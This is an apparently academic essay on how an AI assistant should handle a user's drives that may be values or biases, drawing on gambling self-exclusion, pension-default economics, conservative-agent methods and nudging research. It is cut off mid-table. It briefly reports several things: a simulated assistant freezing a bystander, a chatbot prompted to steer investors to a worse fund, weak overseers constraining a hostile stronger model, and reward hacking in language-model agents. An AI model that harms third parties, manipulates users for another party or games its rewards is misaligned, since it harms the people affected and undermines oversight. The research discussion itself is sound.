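An assistant that removes a person's options on its own initiative is treating her drive as a bias. If she asks for the removal, the assistant can rely on her authority over her own life, without judging whether the drive is a bias. Voluntary gambling bans are the largest working example of removal by request. Gamstop (2026), which runs the UK's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, reported in July that 614,738 people were excluding themselves, more than half for the maximum term of five years.

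Gambling bans seem to help, with limits. In one study reviewed in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024), people had fewer gambling problems after six months of exclusion. In another programme, about a third of participants broke the ban. Online poker players spent less in the year after their bans ended than similar players who had never excluded themselves, but heavy gamblers who had chosen bans of less than three months spent just as much. In a randomised trial, a seven-day ban didn't change how much people gambled soon afterwards, but it did reduce their cravings, which gives some support to the idea that an option can be a burden while it is available.

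Asking for a ban still does not prove that the person regards the urge as a bias. Riley and colleagues describe an online platform where half of those who excluded themselves had held an account for less than a week. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, an interview study in Sweden, found that some people used a ban to show others that they were willing to quit.

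A gym experiment gives stronger evidence for caution. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went a certain number of times in four weeks. The only reason to choose the conditional offer is to commit oneself to going, and 64% chose it when the target was eight visits. But when the researchers offered $80 for going fewer times than the target, between 27% and 34% chose that over the unconditional $80. A later version of the paper reports that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. Telling members how often they had gone in the past, and that people like them tended to overestimate how often they would go, reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimate that members who took the contracts lost $8 to $19 each on average.

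Savings plans can fail in the same way. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own instalment plan and penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to make them keep to the plan.

### Options that belong to someone else

An assistant can also preserve one person's options by reducing another's. Yang and colleagues studied this with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach goals on a five-by-five grid, where boxes can block their way. Yang and colleagues count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, averaged over the episode, is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

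Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two objectives, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to infer the user's goal and help reach it. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
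|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for interference, but it still did harm. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the episode.

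The percentages show that an assistant concerned with one person's options doesn't automatically protect other people's, but they come from small simulated worlds and don't predict how often a real assistant would harm anyone. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where there had been harm, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two people equally was a choice, and nothing in the simulation shows that it was fair. The savings assistant has to make the same kind of choice if it keeps cash within the worker's reach by drawing on an account she shares with her husband.

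### What waiting costs

Keeping options open takes time, and some options expire. Suppose the worker earns $40,000 and is 30 years from retirement. Raising her rate from 5% to 8% would add $1,200 a year to her pension. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a year of waiting leaves her with about $3,900 less when she retires. If her employer matches extra contributions only in the year she makes them, she also loses that year's match for good. In the meantime she has the $1,200 to spend and, on the value reading, the peace she wanted. But waiting isn't neutral, because it leaves her contributions where they would be if the assistant had already accepted the value reading.

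Acting early can also close options, since she may not be able to withdraw money from a pension for decades. Whether to wait depends on how likely she is to decide soon. Suppose an irreversible step is worth 10 if she would eventually approve of it and −10 if she wouldn't. The assistant puts the chance of approval at 60%, and a year's delay reduces the gain from 10 to 8. Acting now is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the assistant waits and she decides within the year, it takes the step only if she approves, which is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If she hasn't decided by then and the assistant acts anyway, the result is worth 4.8 − 4 = 0.8. If the probability that she decides within the year is s, waiting is worth 0.8 + 4s, which is better than acting now only if s is above 0.3.

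The assistant can make this calculation even if her drive is indeterminate, because the 60% and s are predictions about what she will say, and she will either say it or not. The calculation also shows a problem with waiting "until she settles the question". After six years of silence, s may be very low. If there is no fact for her to discover and she has no wish to decide, she may never settle it, and a policy meant to be temporary would leave her at 5% for good.

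### A procedure

The assistant should first list which options each step would rule out, for whom, and by what date. It should then prefer steps that the person can undo. For the worker, putting the extra 3% in an account she can draw on at any time leaves her more options than paying it into her pension. She would still have less to spend each month, so she should agree to it first. If she asks for a step that she can't undo, the assistant should ask her once to confirm it.

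A step should count as reversible only if the person is likely to reverse it in practice. Someone who never changes her arrangements won't reverse the assistant's changes either, however easy the form is to fill in, so a trial arrangement for her should end on a fixed date unless she renews it.

If a person asks to give up an option, the assistant should help her do it for a limited time she chooses. It should first tell her how well she has kept to similar plans, and check that she wouldn't agree just as readily to the opposite commitment. A block or a waiting period is safer than a fine, since many people pay the fine and still don't change.

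How the term should end depends on the drive. Under Gamstop's rules, people on five-year bans can choose automatic renewal and switch it off only in the last six months of a term. Without renewal, the ban stays active for up to seven more years unless the person asks for its removal, according to SBC News (2025). Continuing by default suits a craving, which might otherwise return on the day the ban expires, and the Swedish users wanted clearer obstacles at that point. It would suit the worker badly, because with her inertia, any commitment that continued until she objected would become permanent.

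Every arrangement also needs a review date before the first option expires. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that assistants could check in with users periodically, as people do in their relationships. At the review, the assistant should show the worker what she has lost by waiting, which options remain open and which deadlines come next. It could insist that she pick a rate before continuing, but if she can close the message without choosing, someone still has to choose the default rate that will apply the next morning.

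## Setting a conservative default

If the worker closes the assistant's message without choosing, some contribution rate still applies. The obvious choice is a conservative rate, one that does tolerably well whether her inertia is a value or a bias. But people use "conservative" for at least three policies: changing little, keeping things as they are, and avoiding the worst outcome. These are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice.

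### Three meanings of "conservative"

Suppose the worker's employer is moving its pension plan to a new provider, and anyone who doesn't return a form will start with a contribution rate of 0%. She hasn't returned hers. The assistant can let her rate fall to 0%, keep it at her present 5%, or enrol her at 6%, the highest rate her employer matches. The table shows the assistant's estimates of how many dollars she would lose each year.

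| What the assistant does | Loss on the value reading | Loss on the bias reading | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her rate fall to 0% | 600 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Carries over 5% | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Enrols her at 6% | 400 | 500 | 500 |

An assistant that tries to change little compares each step with doing nothing, so it does nothing and her contributions stop. An assistant that tries to keep the status quo has to step in and hold her at 5%. One that tries to avoid the worst case enrols her at 6%, because the most she can lose at that rate is $500.

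The last of these policies is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result across the readings is best. Unlike the unanimity rule, it requires comparing losses on one reading with losses on the other. If we tripled every loss on the value reading, the worst result of enrolling her at 6% would be a loss of $1,200, and under maximin we would choose 5% instead.

### Two versions from machine learning

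Attainable utility preservation is a machine-learning version of changing little. It addresses the problem that a designer's reward R usually leaves things out, such as not breaking the furniture. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals as well. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action a in state s. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the agent then maximises

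R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The idea is that an action with large effects on many unrelated goals probably also affects something people care about. The auxiliary goals needn't be anyone's real goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

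The baseline matters a great deal. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares seven agents in five small simulated worlds. The standard version of the method, which compares each action with doing nothing, gave the best outcome in all five. A variant that measures change from the starting state failed in two, including a test of whether the agent interferes with events it should leave alone. An agent that tries to preserve the starting state has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, just as the savings assistant has to intervene in the move between providers to hold the worker at 5%.

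Overman and Bayati point out that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjust λ after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the latest action, α is the average loss the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after doing harm and less cautious after harmless actions. In a test on software problems, weak overseers constrained a stronger model with hostile aims. To use this method, though, the savings assistant would need someone to decide what counts as a loss. If it raises the worker's rate to 8% and she doesn't react, ℓₜ depends on how we interpret her inertia.

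Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the worst case. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a human adviser, might take by estimated score, then picks at random from the best fraction q rather than always taking the top one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the adviser. If the adviser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance. This limit applies however we count harm, so it holds whether the worker's inertia is a value or a bias. But it only limits harm relative to the adviser, and an adviser who routinely leaves clients at their defaults may be doing harm already.

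*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to chatbots. Developers often have a model write several answers and keep the one that a learned reward model scores highest, but that answer may score highest because of the reward model's errors. The paper proposes choosing more pessimistically. Its formal analysis assumes that the learned reward approximates a true one. If the worker's drive is indeterminate, there may be no true reward, and a pessimistic assistant would only be choosing with the less favourable reading in mind.

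Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of older safety tests for language models and found that apparently safe behaviour can also come from misunderstanding the task. An assistant that leaves the worker at 5% may not have noticed that her rate could be changed.

### The cost of leaving a default

Machine-learning methods for caution weren't designed for people who stay wherever someone puts them. Economists who study pension defaults have a model of this behaviour. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020), a person facing a default d chooses the option x that maximises

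u(x) − γ · 1{x ≠ d}.

Here u(x) is how good option x is for her, apart from any burden of leaving the default d. The term 1{x ≠ d} equals 1 if she leaves the default and 0 if she stays. γ is the as-if cost, which is how burdensome leaving would have to be for her observed inertia to be rational. She leaves only when u(x*) − u(d) is greater than γ, where x* is the option she likes best.

Her welfare has almost the same formula:

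w = u(x) − πγ · 1{x ≠ d}.

The new term π, the normative share, is the fraction of the as-if cost that counts as a real loss to her. It is 1 if her inertia is entirely a value and 0 if it is entirely a bias, but it could also fall in between.

Goldin and Reck show that π depends on which explanation of default effects is right. If people rationally avoid the work of comparing plans, π is 1. If they never notice that they have a choice, π is 0. Someone who gives future benefits half the weight they deserve will act as if a form were twice as much trouble as it is, so π is 0.5. If people are reluctant to give up what they already have, the value of π is controversial.

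With enough data and some assumptions, an economist can estimate u and γ from people's choices under different defaults. But π appears only in the formula for welfare, so it doesn't affect those choices and can't be estimated from them. This is a one-parameter version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with planners and rewards.

Finding the psychological cause of the inertia doesn't settle π either. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) report an experiment in which enrolling employees in Afghanistan in a savings account by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would. They attribute this largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Even if the worker's inertia has the same causes, the assistant still has to decide how much of that effort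 to count as a loss to her. The same ambiguity affects the policies that Goldin and Reck (2018) discuss in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, on health insurance, unclaimed benefits and moving to a new neighbourhood.

### Why the best policy reverses

An employer can also do without a default, for example by making new employees pick a rate before they start work. Another method is a penalty default, a rate so unattractive that everybody leaves it. Forcing a choice makes no difference to people who would have left the ordinary default anyway. For each person who would have stayed, it changes welfare by

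u(x*) − u(d) − πγ.

This person would have stayed with the default because u(x*) − u(d) was no greater than γ. If π is 0, forcing her to choose gets her the option she likes best with no loss of welfare. If π is 1, she bears the full as-if cost for a gain that is no larger, and usually smaller. Goldin and Reck prove that forced choice is the best policy when π is low enough for everyone and the worst when it is high enough. The only exception is when everyone wants the same option, because the employer can then make it the default.

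Suppose γ is $2,000 for every worker at a firm. The default rate suits half of them perfectly and costs the other half $1,500 each. Since $1,500 is less than $2,000, nobody leaves the default, and the average loss is $750 whatever π is. If the firm forces everyone to choose, each worker gets the rate they like best but bears a real cost of $2,000π.

| Normative share (π) | Average loss with the default | Average loss with forced choice |
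|---|---|---|
| 0 | $750 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $750 | $400 |
| 0.375 | $750 | $750 |
| 0.6 | $750 | $1,200 |
| 1 | $750 | $2,000 |

The policies tie at π = 0.375, which is the average loss among the people who stay, divided by their average as-if cost. Economists can estimate both amounts, but they can't tell from choices whether the real π is above or below 0.375.

The firm could still improve its default without knowing π. Suppose a worker's loss grows with the square of the distance between her rate and her favourite. A default halfway between the two groups' favourite rates would then cost every worker $375. Nobody would leave it, so its average loss is lower than the original default's at every value of π, and therefore on every reading. It isn't better for every worker, though, because those who liked the original rate are worse off. Forced choice is still better than this new default when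 π is below about 0.19.

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) derives a more general version of this threshold, for when the cost of leaving becomes small and people's favourite options are spread smoothly over a range. Those who stay then lose between nothing and the full as-if cost, and a third of it on average. So if more than a third of the as-if cost is real, the employer should choose roughly the default that fewest people leave, and if less than a third is real, roughly the one that most people leave. These rules assume that the sizes of the cost and the bias are unrelated to which option someone prefers.

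The threshold disappears if there are only a few options or if many people want exactly the same one. In those cases, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that a default few people opt out of is approximately best even when the bias is large. People whose favourite option is the default lose nothing by staying, so forced choice has less to correct.

### What the pension data show

Goldin and Reck applied their model to an American firm that matched half of each employee's pension contributions, up to 6% of pay. They estimated that 60% of employees acted as if leaving the default had a cost. At the median salary of $40,000, this as-if cost averaged $2,028, counting employees who had none. One employee in ten had an as-if cost above 15% of salary, or $6,000 at the median.

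If the firm has to pick a default between 0% and 15%, 6% is best whatever π is. Fewer employees leave this default than any other, and it gets them the full employer match. If the firm can also force employees to choose, forced choice is better than the 6% default when π is below about 0.08, which is about $160 for the median employee, and worse when π is above that.

The threshold is low because 6% is already close to what many employees want. When π is 0, the 6% default leaves people about $160 a year worse off on average than if everyone got their favourite rate at no cost. Dividing $160 by the average as-if cost of $2,028 gives about 0.08.

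Goldin and Reck judge which side of the threshold is more plausible by putting a dollar value on the effort of choosing a rate. The median employee earns about $19 an hour, so choosing would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162. They think this is implausibly long, which would make forced choice the better policy. But they acknowledge that pension decisions are hard and that people may pay more than their hourly wage to avoid them. On the value reading, the savings worker also cares about keeping her money matters out of sight, and an estimate based on the time it takes to fill in a form leaves that out.

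Forced choice is also riskier than the 6% default. Across all values of π, the default costs the median employee about $160 to $200, while forced choice costs between nothing and $1,760. The cost of the default varies little because π affects only the people who leave it, and they tend to have low as-if costs. Forced choice imposes these costs on everyone, including those who most wanted to avoid them.

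So far, the model assumes that people who choose a savings rate pick the right one. But *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey at a large American company in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and only 3% did so. If employees would save too little even when choosing actively, forcing them to choose is less useful. In Goldin and Reck's simulations, an average shortfall of around 7% is enough to make forced choice the wrong policy at any value of π. With larger shortfalls, the best default eventually rises to 15%. A designer then has to make disputed judgements about both people's reluctance to choose and the choices they make.

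### Why an earlier study found a stable answer

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) considers several explanations of why people stay at pension defaults, including the effort of leaving, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. Goldin and Reck report that the best default was quite stable across these explanations, which suggested that policymakers didn't need to settle whether the inertia was a mistake. But Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov themselves defend two very different defaults, zero and the highest contribution rate the employer matches.

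Goldin and Reck find the same stability when they compare only ordinary defaults, and they extend the result to every explanation that fits their model. They attribute it largely to the employer match, which makes 6% attractive to so many people that other differences hardly matter. They call this a fortunate coincidence that may not occur with other kinds of default.

The two papers disagree because Goldin and Reck allow employers to force a choice. Bernheim and colleagues excluded extremely high default rates because they exceeded the legal limits on contributions, but an employer could require an answer instead. Bernheim and colleagues considered a penalty on people who stay at the default, but didn't examine how the penalty's value depends on why people stay. Some of their models also use assumptions that Goldin and Reck consider roughly equivalent to π = 0.01. That is well below the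 threshold of 0.08, so forced choice would have looked better than the 6% default.

A penalty could improve on both policies, but the employer would have to know π to set it. In the 2020 version of Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's paper, the employer charges people who stay at the default and shares the money equally among all workers. The ideal charge equals the part of the as-if cost that isn't a real loss, which at the firm in the example is $2,000 × (1 − π), or $1,000 if π is 0.5. Workers who lose $1,500 at the default would then leave the default, and those who like it would stay. The average real loss would be $500, compared with $750 under the default alone and $1,000 under forced choice. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell warn that, if the hard part is working out what one wants, people may avoid the charge by choosing a rate almost identical to the default without thinking about it.

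### When people leave by themselves

The as-if cost may be much smaller than these examples suggest. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates it at about $250, using data from more than 100 American pension plans and a British survey. An earlier version of the paper explains why previous estimates were in the thousands. A worker who isn't enrolled now can make up for it by contributing more later, so not enrolling costs her less than it appears, and a smaller as-if cost is enough to explain why she doesn't enrol. The effects of defaults also fade. Automatic enrolment raised savings after one year, but much of the gain had gone after three.

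A smaller as-if cost can remove the conflict between the readings. If γ were $250 at the firm in the example, every worker who stood to lose $1,500 would leave on her own. Only half the workers would leave, so the default would have an average real cost of 125π, compared with 250π for forced choice. The default would be at least as good at every value of π, so the unanimity rule selects it. Some conflict would remain at a firm where people lose smaller amounts by staying, but much less would be at stake.

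Averages can also hide people who stay at a default that suits them badly. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12 Percent Default Contribution Rate* studies a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12%, which probably made 12% a poor rate. Employees who stayed at 12% had incomes about a third lower than their contribution rate would have predicted. Some may have had good reasons to stay, but a designer who expects everyone to leave a bad default should check who stays.

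### Whether any default avoids taking a side

A firm can sometimes choose a default without deciding whether its employees' inertia is a value or a bias. If it compares only ordinary rates and finds that 6% has the lowest average loss at every value of π, it can adopt 6%. It still makes other assumptions, for example that employees know which rate is best for them.

Having a default at all is harder to defend as neutral. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stay in the plan they are put in, and its supporters describe it as harnessing inertia. If that inertia is a bias, the employer is using a bias to decide how much people save. Requiring people to choose isn't neutral either, because it is the better policy only if a small enough part of their reluctance to act reflects a real loss to them.

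Maximin gives a reason to prefer the default without settling π. In the example, the worst average loss is $750 with the default and $2,000 with forced choice. In the pension data, these losses are about $200 and $1,760. But the result depends on which values of π are admissible. If nobody could seriously defend a value above 0.3, the worst average loss from forced choice in the example would be $600, and forced choice would be the maximin option. A designer could weight the values of π instead, but would need to justify the weights.

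The savings worker presents a further difficulty because she already has a rate. Suppose the assistant is confident that 8% would suit her best, apart from any wish to be left alone. In Goldin and Reck's model, it should make 8% her default whatever π is, because she would get the best rate without having to leave the default. But this result holds only if the default doesn't affect how good a rate is for her, and on the value reading it does. If the assistant moved her quietly, it would be accepting the bias reading without estimating π.

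The assistant should therefore treat a new employee differently from someone who has been in the plan for years. For a new employee, it can choose the rate that does best across the admissible readings, which will often be the highest rate the employer matches. For the worker already contributing 5%, keeping that rate until the next review is reasonable, although waiting always means treating the drive as a value for the time being.

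The assistant may also be able to make leaving the default easier. If the as-if cost in the firm example fell from $2,000 to $1,400, the workers who lose $1,500 would leave on their own. The default's average real cost would then be 700π, compared with 1,400π for forced choice, so the default would be at least as good at every value of π. A shorter form might achieve this if workers stay because of the paperwork. If they stay because they dislike thinking about old age, the assistant would have to change how the choice looks to them or help them think it through.

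## Flagging the tension by nudging or boosting

An assistant that tries to influence a choice without making it often starts by pointing out the drive behind the choice. Suppose a man bought airline shares at $50 each that now trade at $30, and he tells his investing assistant that he won't sell until he gets his money back. The assistant replies, "This may be a bias." Many investors hold on to losing shares like this, and economists often attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size.

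### What the word "bias" assumes

The account record shows that he has kept the shares. To investigate whether he is keeping them because of the price he paid, the assistant could ask if he would also keep them had he bought at $20. But calling the drive a bias also implies that the price he paid ought not to matter to him, and neither the record nor his answer can show that.

On the bias reading, the $50 is irrelevant, and he should care only about what his remaining $3,000 will earn. On the value reading, he is willing to give up some future return because selling would make him accept that he has lost $2,000. An assistant that calls his reluctance to sell a bias has chosen the first reading before hearing his reasons.

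Telling an investor that his drive "may" be a bias still isn't neutral. The "may" expresses doubt, which is appropriate if the answer is unknown. But if nothing settles whether the drive is a value or a bias, there is no answer to doubt, and he may come away believing that he has a fault nobody has confirmed yet. An even-handed assistant would also have to warn investors who sell quickly that they may be neglecting a value. That would sound strange, which suggests that the usual warning depends on a view about how people ought to invest.

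### How nudges differ from boosts

A nudge steers behaviour by changing how a choice appears, while leaving every option open. A boost builds a person's ability to decide, which they can use or ignore. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) compare the two on seven dimensions, and three matter most here.

| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Behaviour | Competence |
| What happens when it ends | Behaviour usually returns to what it was | The effect should last, if the boost was meant to be long-term |
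| Whether the person must cooperate | No, and they may not notice it | Yes, so they must know what it is for |

Retirement saving illustrates the difference. In a nudge called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to raise their contributions whenever they get a pay rise. The scheme works because people mind a future sacrifice less than an immediate one, and because inertia then keeps them enrolled. As a possible boost, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest teaching simple saving rules and helping people feel connected to their future selves. In one experiment they cite, people who interacted with computer-aged images of themselves were more likely to choose a later payment over an immediate one.

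A warning is harder to classify. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, counts warnings and reminders as "educative" nudges. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think these largely overlap with short-term boosts, which help with the current choice and require some attention but aren't meant to leave a lasting skill. The warning "This may be a bias" belongs in this overlap, since it gives the investor something to think about but also suggests what he should conclude.

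One proposed way to tell a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention. If behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. The test can fail because a nudge that someone meets every day can create a habit that lasts after the nudge is gone. It also doesn't show whether a lasting change was good for the person.

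Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, offer a checklist for choosing between nudging and boosting. They call nudging questionable when people's goals are uncertain or when individuals have conflicting goals. The checklist therefore counts against nudging both when nobody knows whether a drive is a value or a bias, because the person's goals are then uncertain, and when the drive is indeterminate, because its two readings give the person conflicting goals. But boosts work only for people who are able and motivated to learn. The savings worker who ignores every message will ignore a boost too, and her savings rate won't change.

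### The argument over boosts

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, object that nudging treats people as deficient and underrates their ability to reason and learn. They list loss aversion, status quo bias and inertia among the limitations that nudgers try to exploit. Calling loss aversion a limitation is also a problem for a value learner, because it assumes that loss aversion is a bias rather than a value.

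The philosopher Luc Bovens doubts that boosts are morally better than nudges. In *The ethics of boost* (2025), he discusses a graphic about breast-cancer screening. Of 200 women who aren't screened, four die of breast cancer. Of 200 who are screened, three die, but another three go through treatment they didn't need. Women who understand this may decide against screening, and more of them may then die. Bovens suggests that health officials might sometimes "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

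In *A reply to Luc Bovens* (2025), Hertwig, Michie and colleagues point out that the graphic leaves out false alarms, which women also need to consider. They add that women differ in how they weigh these outcomes, and that officials who ignore such differences shouldn't make the trade-off for them.

Bovens is right that helping people understand a choice can lead to worse results by an official's standard. But a woman who cares a great deal about avoiding needless treatment may not share that standard. An official who boosts less so that more women get screened has settled the trade-off for her. An investing assistant would do the same if it withheld the reasons for holding a share because investors who heard them might earn less.

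Bovens has a stronger argument about permission, which is that people still act autonomously when they nudge themselves or let someone else do it, such as a spouse who plans healthy meals. For example, users of an app called one sec choose which apps they want to open less, and it makes them wait a few seconds before each one opens. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less. A person's request can therefore justify a nudge, just as it can justify a gambling ban.

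Bovens also thinks that the labels "nudge" and "boost" aren't enough to determine whether a policy is acceptable. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, likewise say the distinction makes no normative difference. Hertwig and colleagues reply that policymakers can learn from the labels what each approach assumes about people. They also warn that labelling people can backfire, and argue that treating the public as deficient during the COVID-19 pandemic damaged trust and made people less willing to follow the rules. If they are right, telling an investor he is biased could make him trust the assistant less and so be less likely to listen to it.

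### Whether boosts take a side too

A boost needs some standard of good choice to determine which ability to build. Sometimes that standard is uncontroversial. Researchers have taught people to work out what a positive medical test means by turning percentages into numbers of patients, and they still had the skill 15 weeks later. These problems have correct answers, so the training helps people whatever they value.

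Age-progressed portraits are different, because they make people favour later rewards. A designer who trains only this ability assumes that people care too little about the future. To treat the savings worker's two readings equally, the designer would also have to help her notice what she gains from not having to think about her pension. Teaching her how returns compound is closer to neutral, because she can use that knowledge to decide that a larger pension is worth the trouble, or to see how much money her peace of mind costs her and still choose it.

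So the designer can apply the unanimity rule to the skill itself by asking whether it would be useful on every admissible reading. The test is demanding, because a skill can be useful in principle while the examples used to teach it all favor the same reading.

### Choice engines

In a 2024 article, *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI*, Sunstein makes a broader case for AI advice. He argues that people often lack information and have biases that lead them to harm their future selves. He calls these harms internalities. An AI that knew the products and the consumer could save people money and time and protect their health. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants these "choice engines" to leave them a lot of freedom.

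To help the investor, a choice engine would have to calculate his internality. Suppose it estimates that his $3,000 would earn $150 a year more in an index fund than in the airline. If it counts the whole $150 as a cost he imposes on himself, it treats the comfort he gets from not selling as worthless. If it subtracts something for that comfort, it has to determine how much of his reluctance reflects a value rather than a bias. This is the same problem as choosing the normative share for a pension default, and personal data won't solve it if the drive is indeterminate.

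Hertwig and colleagues quote the article's claim about consumers' biases as an example of the deficit view. Sunstein himself raises other dangers, including that AI may have its own biases and that self-interested companies may use it to exploit people. Researchers have since found evidence of both.

### What happened when AI advised on four biases

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", tested AI advice on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (BIT, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI, and a second could click to ask a chatbot for help. A third saw the chatbot's advice by default, according to the report's summary, but according to its methods section they first had to send the chatbot a message. The fourth had to use a chatbot that asked questions to make them reflect and gave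 no answers. All the chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each scenario came in two versions that differed in a supposedly irrelevant detail. The table shows how much that detail changed people's answers, calculated from BIT's regressions. The first row is in births per day and the others are in percentage points.

| Bias | No AI | AI on request | AI shown by default | AI that prompts reflection |
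|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Sunk costs | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Advice shown by default significantly reduced three of the four biases but tripled the decoy effect. AI available on request clearly reduced anchoring but enlarged the decoy effect. The reflective chatbot made no clear difference to any of the four.

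The scenarios differ in whether they have a correct answer. In the anchoring scenario, people estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. The true figure is about 9,900. The table lists 800 for advice shown by default, while BIT's own chart lists 2,000, but both are large reductions. In the outcome bias scenario, people imagined being a taxi driver whose passenger wanted only to reach the airport on time. One route makes drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. The first is better even if the driver's last trip on it went badly, because one trip is weak evidence compared with an accurate average.

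The sunk-cost scenario is a less clear case of bias. A club had booked a hotel room for its meeting, then a library offered a better room for free. In the first version the club had already paid the full $300, and in the second it had paid $30 and still owed $270. On the facts given, the library is the better choice in both. But switching saves the club money only in the second version, where it avoids the remaining $270, so someone with a small reason to prefer the hotel could sensibly stay in the first version and switch in the second. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore not be bias.

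The decoy scenario offered an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online one for $125. Some people also saw a decoy, print alone for $125. Nobody has reason to take the decoy, and adding it shouldn't change which of the other two a person prefers, though that preference is a matter of taste. BIT found in its own tests that the chatbot could correctly explain how the decoy pushes people towards the $125 bundle, then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice in the same answer.

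The chatbot helped most when the choice depended on a fact and did the most harm when it depended on taste. There were only four scenarios, so this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's record with factual errors when deciding whether loss aversion is a value.

BIT also asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. The gap in approval between the two was 71 points without AI and 56 with the reflective chatbot. BIT suggests that reflection made people more consistent, but a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who thinks using a man as an obstacle is worse than diverting a train can consistently give different answers.

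When the researchers removed the AI and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost problems, the groups did not differ significantly. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, advice shown by default worked on sunk costs as a nudge, or at most as a short-term boost. The reflective chatbot had little effect even while people were using it. One brief conversation is also a weak test of whether an AI can teach a lasting skill.

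Of the participants who started, 94% of those without AI finished, compared with only 70% of those shown the advice by default and 65% of those given the reflective chatbot. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this uneven dropout could greatly weaken or even reverse some of the results.

### When the adviser favours an option

The danger of self-interested advice shows up most clearly when one option is provably worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people decide how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then choose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. If x is the amount invested each period, the final values are proportional to

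A: (x − 2) × 0.91 and B: (x − 6) × 0.97.

For someone investing 50 units, fund A gives 43.68 and fund B gives 42.68, so A is better. For someone investing 100, A gives 89.18 and B gives 91.18, so B is better. The index multiplies both funds' figures equally, so the better fund for each investor stays the same however the index performs and however much risk the investor likes.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The researchers instructed a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen fund, and compared it with human advisers who earned a commission on the fund they had to promote. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

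| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
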